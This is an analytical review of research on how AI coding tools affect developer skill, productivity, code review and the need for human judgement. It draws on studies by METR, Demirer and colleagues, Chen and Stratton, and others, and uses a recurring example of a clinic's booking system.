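Someone who takes over when an agent gets stuck needs to know how the code works. Programmers traditionally learned this by writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects that learning in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant based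 on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

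How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who only had it write code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. But participants chose their own approach, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats this contrast as descriptive, unlike the difference between the randomised groups. The people who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

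The experiment measured how well people learned an unfamiliar library in about an hour. It didn't test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or whether the clinic's developer would forget her own system after a year of approving agents' changes. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people have to think less about what to ask.

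### Whether anyone has to understand the code

Ewerlöf holds that owners must understand their code, but he lists personal software, demonstrations of an idea, throwaway automation and cyberattacks as work that doesn't strictly require anyone to read the code. Mistakes in the first three do little harm, and cyberattacks are meant to cause harm. For other software, he thinks the effort people put into understanding the code should depend on how many users a failure would affect, how far it could spread and how soon somebody would notice. By this standard, the clinic's developer might skim the code for reminders but study every line that decides who can open treatment notes.

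In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Eini writes that people need a mental model of how data flows through a system and how its parts relate, even if they don't read all the code. Without one, they approve changes they can't judge. He doubts that anyone could meaningfully maintain 30,000 new lines of AI code a day. He thinks good structure helps agents too, because clear boundaries let a model work on one part without loading the rest. He calls having agents write, test and review one another's work "genuinely insane for anything that matters".

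A reader replied to Eini that there is little reason to worry about source code if software is so easy to generate, since the code could be recreated every time. One answer, from Eini's other post, is that the new code would not have been through the review, testing and real use that the existing code has survived.

A stronger reply is that exhaustive testing by agents can replace reading the code. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, because compilers have proved reliable. The comparison of SkyWalking's old and new engines probably revealed more faults than a person would have found by reading all the changed code. Agents can write and run such tests at a scale no human team could match.

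Testing can't cover every case, since a program with 30 yes-or-no settings has more than a billion combinations. Proofs can, but only for properties that somebody has stated. Knowing the right result is harder. Source code determines what the compiler's output must do, whereas a manager's request leaves much of what an agent's program should do unspecified. The test that expects 16 reminders would pass every night for years. As Eini points out, somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do if one agent reviews another's code.

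That person may not need to read code. An agent could write a plain list of who gets which message and when, and the clinic's receptionist would spot the double reminder in it. So the reply is strongest for behaviour that people can see and judge from outside. It is weaker for a hidden way into patients' records, which nobody may notice until a stranger uses it. It also doesn't address what happens if no agent can fix a fault and no person knows where to start.

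A long experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give copies of one system to several teams that use agents to write the code. In some teams, people would study every change, and in the others they would see only test results and the running program. All the teams would receive the same few hundred requests, and halfway through, a fact about the outside world that no test covered would change. The researchers would count the failures that reached users, time the repairs and record whether later changes took more work than early ones. If the teams that never read code did as well on all of these measures, Ewerlöf and Eini would be wrong about systems of that kind. If those teams did well until an agent got stuck and then took weeks to recover, Ewerlöf and Eini would have a good case.

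Existing work covers parts of such an experiment. Patel and colleagues stopped after two changes and didn't have people make the second. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) has agents redo changes recorded in real projects, to compare how fast debt grows from release to release with how fast it grew when people made the changes. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that current data can't show whether AI is eroding human skill across the population, because records of AI use don't measure what people can do without it. Fan proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints or feedback.

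## Measured gains from AI in new projects and in mature ones

A project can gain a lot of coding speed from AI and still need a lot of human judgement. People often cite measurements of how much faster programmers work with AI when they argue about where software development needs human judgement, but these studies measure speed, not the amount of judgement the work needs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 100 hours to build the clinic's booking system without AI. She spends 40 of them talking to the staff and deciding what the software should do, and 60 writing and testing code. If an AI agent cuts the 60 hours to six, the project takes 46 hours. The talking and deciding still take 40 hours, so their share of the work rises from 40% to almost 90%.

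Five years later, the manager wants invoices rounded to the nearest ten cents. The developer knows which line to edit and finishes in ten minutes. Writing a prompt for an agent and checking the result would also take her ten minutes, so AI saves no time here, even though the change needs hardly any judgement.

A larger speed-up in new projects than in mature systems doesn't by itself show that new projects need people less. The conclusion depends on why the time went up or down.

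### A small server from a complete brief

People still quote the result of the first controlled experiment on AI use by professional programmers, although it is now dated. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, were given GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. The other 50 could use anything else, including internet searches.

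Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The Copilot group was also seven percentage points more likely to finish, but that difference could be due to chance.

The brief specified the error code for each kind of bad request and the format of a response, down to the blank lines, and it listed cases that the programmers could ignore. They could also see the twelve tests that their program had to pass. In Zave and Jackson's terms, they received a complete specification and didn't need to know anything about the world or what anyone wanted from the server, so the experiment measured only implementation.

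Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't studied large shared projects or code quality. Three of the four worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study that extended the work to a broader population found a smaller gain.

### Experts in projects they knew well

METR tested AI on mature projects in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

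Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The researchers calculated the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

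so a negative number means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, the result was +19%, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the 19% allows for this.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the experiment, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, although it had slowed them down. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

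Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these fit the view that people matter most in mature systems: AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they already knew well, and developers relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about.

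The other three explanations have more to do with the AI tools of early 2025 and how people used them. The models handled large, complicated code bases badly. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code that Cursor generated, and they spent time reading and testing much of the code they rejected. Because they thought AI was helping, they may also have kept using it when it wasn't.

One participant's experience shows how weak tools could cause much of the slowdown. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He did nine tasks with AI and ten without, in about 31 hours of recorded work. With AI, he spent much of his time correcting it instead of writing code he already had a clear idea of. When he asked for a large number of tests, the agent didn't follow the project's conventions, such as linking each test to the bug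 report behind it, although the neighbouring files were full of examples. He had to check its work and keep rewording his prompt. He thought such failures would matter much less in a new project, which would have no existing style to match.

The models were also surprisingly bad at implementing web standards, the public documents that jsdom follows. They tended to write from an outdated memory of a standard instead of reading the current text. One kept adding a constant that the standard doesn't contain.

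Nearly all of this was documented. The project's habits were visible in its files, and the standards are on the web. The maintainer was faster because he already knew both, while the agent made poor use of what it could read. A better agent could use that information well without learning anything from him. The line kept for backwards compatibility is a stronger example of a need for human knowledge, because the code may not show why it is there.

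The trial also left out much of the judgement involved in deciding what a project needs, because that happened before timing began. The developers chose and described the tasks before a coin toss determined whether they could use AI, and the researchers asked them to split up any task that would take more than two hours.

Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One example is Peng's server, which they say probably resembled much of the code the model was trained on. But METR's trial included no new projects. Its 19% slowdown and Peng's 56% saving also come from different people using different AI tools almost three years apart, so the difference can't all be attributed to the age of the project.

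### The second METR experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 code bases. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
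|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (METR, 2026). METR reports this as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown because the minus sign refers to the time taken. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

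The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the study would have barred them from using it on a random half of their tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

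Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight take nine hours each and two take one hour each. If she submits all ten, the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she holds back the two that AI speeds up most, the total falls from 80 hours to 72, and the measured saving is only 10%.

A smaller problem was that some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Another was that some developers never finished some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

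The new recruits came from a wider range of projects than the original developers, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. If AI helps most in new projects, the recruits should have saved more time than the returning developers, but their estimated saving was smaller. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the intervals around the two estimates overlap, the recruits' projects included both old and new ones, and the returning developers had already practised using AI in the first trial.

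### Estimates by project age and difficulty

A research group at Stanford University, led by Yegor Denisov-Blanch, compared new projects with mature systems directly. In 2025 it presented estimates of how much AI had raised the output of 136 teams at 27 companies:

| | New projects | Mature systems |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 0–10% |

The difficulty of the task mattered at least as much as the age of the project. Teams gained more from AI on simple tasks in mature systems than on complex tasks in new projects. By these estimates, an agent would have helped more with adding a telephone number to the clinic's old invoices than with designing how a new system should share out patients among four practitioners. Each row of the table still supports the claim that AI does best when it starts from scratch, and so do the two extremes that people usually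 quote, simple work in new projects and complex work in mature systems.

To estimate output, the researchers had experienced programmers rate changes to code on qualities such as difficulty and how long each would take to write. They then trained a model to predict these ratings, so that it could rate every change in a company's records. They didn't count lines of code because that would reward wordy programs. If a team's changes in an average month represented 1,000 hours of an expert's work before the team adopted AI and 1,200 hours afterwards, its output would have risen by 20%.

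This method can cover far more programmers than an experiment can, and it uses their everyday work. But nobody assigned AI to teams at random, so a team that adopted it may have been improving anyway, or may have hired better programmers at the same time. A model trained on experts' ratings can also be inaccurate for AI's code. For example, it may estimate more hours of work for a long, elaborate solution when a simple one would have done the same job. The companies' code is private, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

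More importantly for the question of judgement, the method rates the code but not whether anyone needed it. A well-written booking system that put four patients into three rooms would still count as a full day's output for each day of work on it. A team that used AI to build the wrong thing faster would therefore be measured as more productive.

The data also predate current agents, which can handle tasks many times longer than earlier tools could. The gains are probably larger now, but they may not have grown equally in all four parts of the table. More recent company data confirm that AI still speeds up coding, but don't break down the gains by project age. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, although the gains did not fully carry over into software output.

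### Faster work and more valuable work

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and managers, about how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. For speed, respondents estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. For value, they estimated how much more useful their work had become, and the median answers to three differently worded questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

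The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of data that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. The clinic's developer could similarly use an agent to make an animated map of where patients live, but somebody would still have to decide whether the map was worth having. If it took an hour instead of a working week, she would finish that task about 40 times as fast without helping the patients waiting in the corridor.

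The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These are impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial had misjudged the effect of AI on their own time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. The researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. They found public work by only two, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

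By November, METR was trying a pilot experiment in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The experiment did not rely on impressions or on tasks that the participants had picked, and METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

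Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the figure measures only how much more the newer model helped than the older one. The program already existed, but the participants' aim was as clear as in Peng's experiment, because they could time the program to see whether they had improved it. They didn't have to find out whether anybody wanted it to run faster, or what its users would give up for the extra speed.

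### Research at Anthropic

The strongest sign that AI can speed up a whole organisation comes from Anthropic, one of the companies that build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research and development, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data, including computing power, staff numbers and test scores.

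By one estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many tests of what models can do. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

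METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

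These results don't show whether AI helps more with new code or old. Building a model presumably involves both, since researchers write new experiments and run them on large existing systems, but METR gives no separate figures for the stages of the work. The index may also overstate how fast the models are improving at less well-defined work, because it consists of tests with clear answers.

METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress, but it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

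Doubling the company's progress would require AI to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
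2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour when the computing power stays the same. Methods that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times as much labour.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra puts the necessary increase at roughly tenfold by now.

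She calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar gain of about twelvefold, but METR's earlier work gives reason to distrust such reports. The second step is also sensitive to its assumption, since a smaller increase would be enough if labour mattered more than computing power.

A tenfold gain for researchers would mean more than a tenfold gain in coding speed, unless coding was all they did. METR (2026) has published a formula for the relation between the two:

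U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the researcher's overall gain, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and σ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. The value of σ is close to zero if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, and higher if a researcher can, for instance, run many quick experiments and skip some of the planning. METR doesn't know the true value of σ in AI research and tried a range of values.

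Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast. If σ is close to zero, her overall gain is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times, and even instant coding could only double her output. If σ is 2, the gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times. So if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, either researchers at Anthropic are using faster coding to avoid much of their other work, or AI is also speeding up that other work, which includes deciding what to try next.

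## How the human stages limit what AI adds

METR's formula does not specify how far faster coding can make up for the other work in a project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates this using records from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. The study followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted AI tools. They then wrote far more code but released only a little more software.

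### From lines of code to releases

Code passes through several stages before anyone can use it. The clinic's developer might write 300 lines for a waiting list and save them in four commits, which are recorded changes with short descriptions. She then opens one pull request containing all four. After she merges it, the waiting list goes out in the next release, the packaged version the clinic installs.

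Demirer and colleagues studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Some agents work alongside a developer, who watches and approves what they do. Others work alone on a task and submit a pull request.

The researchers compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a match from 2025 might have been using AI privately. For example, if someone first used an agent on 10 September 2025, her match would be a person who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. They measured each developer's output against her own average before adoption, then compared the two people after 21 to 30 weeks, when the initial experimenting was over.

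| | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The last column adds up the other three, because people who take up agents usually keep the older tools. Agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. All the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The 30% leaves out what agents working alone added to releases, because the researchers couldn't isolate it.

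These are averages of each developer's percentage gain, and they can differ a lot from the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The difference matters here because the least active developers gained the most.

Agents also tend to write wordy code, which inflates the first row of the table. But wordiness can't explain the whole pattern, because the gains from agents working alongside the developer shrank between pull requests and releases. The gains from autocomplete shrank too, even though the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

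People may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To check, the researchers looked at developers who took up Docker, a packaging tool without AI. These developers' commits settled at 23% above the comparison group's, so busyness might account for part of the 109% gain in commits but not most of it.

The figures for releases are the least certain. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, and the researchers had to exclude them because they had no earlier figure for comparison. The results therefore leave out anyone who finished a first program thanks to AI. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted two other products, but different kinds of people may choose different tools. Some projects also release on a schedule. If the clinic's developer publishes an update on the first of every month,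 AI could double what goes into it without changing the number of releases.

### Why unlimited code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The inputs at each stage are the previous stage's output and the work of turning it into something larger, such as reviewing several commits and combining them into a pull request.

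How far extra code can raise output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, σ in METR's formula. The elasticity is close to zero for the clinic's practitioners and treatment rooms, since a fourth practitioner can't treat anybody without a fourth room. It would be very high for two brands of massage oil. The researchers estimate 0.25 for software, which is much nearer to the value for practitioners and rooms.

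Let X be the output of AI and H the human work that goes with it. In this type of formula, an elasticity of σ gives an exponent of (σ − 1)/σ, which is −3 when σ is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X = H = 1, Y = 1. If AI then produces twice as much while people do the same work as before, the bracket becomes ½ × ⅛ + ½ = 0.5625, and Y rises by 21% to 1.21. If X grows without limit, X⁻³ shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^(−1/3), or 1.26. So AI that produced a million times as much code would add 26%, only five points more than AI that produced twice as much. After that, software output can rise another 10% only if people do 10% more work.

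The example uses equal weights for simplicity. The researchers estimate that what comes from the previous stage carries 75% of the weight, which limits the gain after a single stage to 59%. But they count five stages after the writing of lines (files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases), and each one shrinks the gain. If we apply the formula five times with their values, unlimited code raises releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the lines people wrote, had already reached that gain.

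Agents working alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues say these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising a change for whoever reviews it. The limit therefore depends on which stages people still do by hand. The researchers expect the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on more of these stages.

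The value of 0.25 is rough. The researchers chose it to fit the averages for autocomplete in 2022, assuming that every stage works the same way and that people don't shift their time to wherever work piles up. They call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive.

### What the records leave out

All of these stages come after somebody has decided what to write. GitHub doesn't record whether the clinic's developer spent a morning beside the receptionist, and neither a count of releases nor Stanford's ratings of code shows whether anyone needed the software. The study is therefore evidence of a bottleneck in review and release, but it can't show that the start of a project is the bottleneck because it doesn't measure elicitation. Demirer and colleagues mention that their model could include a stage for design and ideas, in which AI proposes options and people choose among them, but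 they had no data on that stage.

Their app store figures offer slightly more direct evidence. Before agents spread, developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store, and by April 2026 they added about 100,000. Yet each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

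Developers may have chosen poorly what to build and made many apps that few people wanted, or people may have limited time to discover and try new apps, however good they are. The researchers can't separate these explanations. The second would hardly apply to the clinic's booking system, which doesn't have to compete for the receptionist's attention.

### Review inside companies

Company records show the strain on reviewers more directly. The November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026) reports its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, but completed tasks rose by only 14%, an increase of borderline statistical significance. The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%.

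The firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% and review labour rose by 43%, a kind of shift that Demirer's model rules out by assumption. The number of reported bugs didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams were approving AI's code without really reading it, but later withdrew the claim for firms like these. He adds that companies that pay to have their engineering analysed may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports would miss many failures in use.

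In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. A firm therefore can't clear its review queue simply by hiring, because newcomers have to learn the system first. These figures fit the view that mature systems depend on people who know them, but they show only whom firms chose, not whether a stranger or an AI reviewer would have done worse. About 79% of the firms had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, possibly because the tools missed too much or because company rules required a person's approval.

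Chen and Stratton also projected that software output will rise 58% by 2031 and then level off if review stays as slow as it is. If review speeds up as fast as coding, they projected a rise of 341%. Woodruff worries that managers will try to reach the second figure by lowering the standard for approval. Their charts would show pull requests going through faster, just as they would if reviewers had found a better way to understand them.

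### The argument that people will remain the limit

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that more capable AI won't remove these limits. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the decision, and delivering a result that somebody stands behind. They compare these layers to a sandwich in which AI has squeezed only the filling, execution. The layers aren't phases of a project, since the clinic's developer decides what to build both when she plans the first version and when the back-pain class comes along. The argument therefore doesn't imply that people matter more in either a new project or a mature system.

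One argument is that writing code never took up most of the work. A 2019 paper found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding takes 9% of the time and the rest of the work stays the same, making coding instant raises output by about 10%. If it takes 61%, output rises to more than two and a half times its previous level.

For evidence on AI, they cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. However, the figure for lines covers one kind of tool, while the figure for releases covers all of them. For that one kind, releases rose by 20%, which makes their case slightly stronger. But none of the stages in the data is a measure of deciding, so the data can't show that deciding held anything back.

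Narayanan and Kapoor also give more general reasons for expecting decision-making to resist automation. A team has to weigh users' needs, market demand, its own organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI will take over some of these decisions, but they think people will then move on to harder ones. Once every company can use AI to make a certain decision well, doing so no longer gives any of them an advantage. Software also keeps getting more complex, so they don't expect the harder decisions to run out.

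Delivering software is hard to automate, they argue, because teams have to answer for what they release. Today's AI is so unreliable that releasing important code without testing and understanding it would endanger the team and its customers. Even if AI became reliable, people could choose to keep humans accountable through shared norms, law and policy. Liability law already does much of this. The engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

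Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both deciding and delivering require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents that open-source developers agreed to share. The most common request was for help in understanding existing code (19%), ahead of writing new code (13%). The developers volunteered, so they may not be typical, but they already use agents to gain the understanding that Narayanan and Kapoor consider a human bottleneck.

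### Would a better agent remove the limit?

The argument is weakest where judgement means knowledge or skill. An agent can find out some of what the clinic's staff know by asking, and GPT-6 Astra built two-thirds of SWE-Clar's commissions correctly after questioning a simulated client. The staff would still have to answer, but that might take an hour of the receptionist's time rather than an engineer's. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute today's need for checking to the unreliability of AI, which is a limit of capability. Agents that work alone already prepare whole pull requests, which people used to do, and this has moved the bottleneck to the stages that follow.

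*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and learn from the result, from a "how loop", in which people or AI build it. Morris expects people to keep authority over the first loop because they are the ones who want what it produces. At the clinic, the owners would still choose between short waits and full days.

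However, they could make that choice in five minutes or hand it over to agents. Morris describes teams whose agents propose improvements to how they work and score each proposal on risk, cost and benefit. The teams then automatically approve proposals with certain scores. People can keep all the authority while spending very little time on it, in which case it wouldn't limit output much.

To avoid this conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor need their claim about ever harder decisions, which holds better for some clients than for others. A company that sells software has to outdo its rivals, but the clinic only wants its bookings to work. Once an agent can settle the wording of reminders and the late-cancellation policy well enough, nobody at the clinic has to look for a harder problem. Even for the software company, people's decisions give an advantage only while people make the hard ones better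 than AI does. The essay gives reasons why those decisions are difficult, but not why AI could never make them better than people do.

Responsibility also takes less time than it may seem to. As the clinic's manager shows, people can answer for a program they can't read if they have someone to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a team accountable for its software must spend time understanding it, which is sensible at present. But if AI reviewers had a long record of catching more faults than people do, an accountable person could reasonably rely on them, unless the law required a human to read the code. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome rules that keep people in charge, but this is a policy recommendation, and its adoption will depend on legislators, courts and companies.

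A more skilled agent would remove only some of these limits. If an agent asked good questions and never made a mistake in code, nobody would need to check that a reminder goes out only once. But it would still have to wait for the manager to come back from holiday and say whether the other practice still uses the large room on Thursdays. The two practitioners would still have to agree on who sees new patients, the insurer's programmers would still have to switch to the new interface, and the owners would still have to sign the lease on a fourth room.

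Some limits begin as gaps in AI's skill and become limits set by company rules. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written changes had caused failures at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all code from AI. The company made the rule because agents lacked skill, but even if they acquire it, the rule will stay until someone with authority changes it. Measurements of slow review in 2026 therefore reflect both what AI can't yet do and what companies don't yet allow it to do.

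### Where engineers' attention moved

If coding takes less time, engineers should be spending more time on something else. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professionals in October 2024 and April 2025. Participants rated how AI had changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). The table gives the averages for the 88 people in this part of the analysis.

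| | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Restructuring code | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In the second round, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code and 2% said more. None of the six averages changed significantly between the rounds. But when Vella and Blincoe grouped the tasks, the balance moved significantly from creating software (writing, restructuring and designing) towards verifying it (testing, debugging and reviewing). Only reviewing ended above 3, so for most tasks the engineers were reporting smaller time savings, not more work than without AI.

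The participants' written comments suggest that the freed time went into telling the AI what they wanted, judging its output, and correcting it. Vella and Blincoe call this "supervisory engineering work". They suspect that engineers don't think of it as reviewing or testing, because it happens while the code is still taking shape. The survey didn't measure how long this work took.

Time spent designing hardly changed, which gives little support to the idea that engineers now spend much more time deciding what to build. But the survey didn't cover talking to clients or finding out requirements, and each participant decided what "designing" meant. So neither this survey nor the GitHub study measures the work most relevant to the view that people are needed at the start of a project.

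The participants became more concerned about maintaining the code. In the second round, 19% named maintainability as their main worry about AI tools, compared with 3% in the first. It was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly.

Both rounds took place before most engineers had agents that work alone, so the balance may be quite different now. Everyone in the survey was still using AI, and people who had given it up might have answered less favourably. Over 40% of respondents lived in New Zealand. The answers are also impressions, and METR's first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge how long their own work takes.

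Supervising may be less pleasant than coding. In both rounds, 84% thought AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the feedback they got on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Vella and Blincoe also cite older automation research by Endsley and Kiris, who found that operators were slower to take over from a failed decision aid because they had been watching instead of working on the problem. This complicates the comparison with a crane operator, because an engineer who only supervises may keep the responsibility but lose some of the ability to step in.

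Morris suggests a way to supervise without reading everything. When the back-pain class gets double reminders, the developer could correct the code or tell the agent to. Morris would rather she changed the instructions and checks that the agent works with, for instance by adding a permanent test that nobody receives two messages about one appointment. She still has to know that two reminders are wrong, but her judgement then applies to every later change and she no longer holds up the queue.

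### Client, product manager or engineer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect continuing demand for software engineers because of the human limits. But much of the judgement comes from other people. At the clinic, the staff know how the day runs, the manager and owners choose between aims, and the manager is accountable to the patients. The engineer mainly contributes skill, such as recognising that an appointment should be able to include several patients.

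A company with thousands of customers has no single client to ask, so it employs product managers to find out what customers want and decide what to build first. Fortune (2026) showed the product chief of Yahoo Finance a slide from one of Narayanan's talks, in which the sandwich has become a hamburger. With AI, the meat has shrunk to a sliver and the buns have grown. "It's totally that," he said. One manager's reaction is weak evidence, and the slide goes further than the June essay, in which AI leaves the two outer layers largely unchanged. Deciding what to build can take up a larger share of a project just because coding takes less time, even if the deciding takes no longer.

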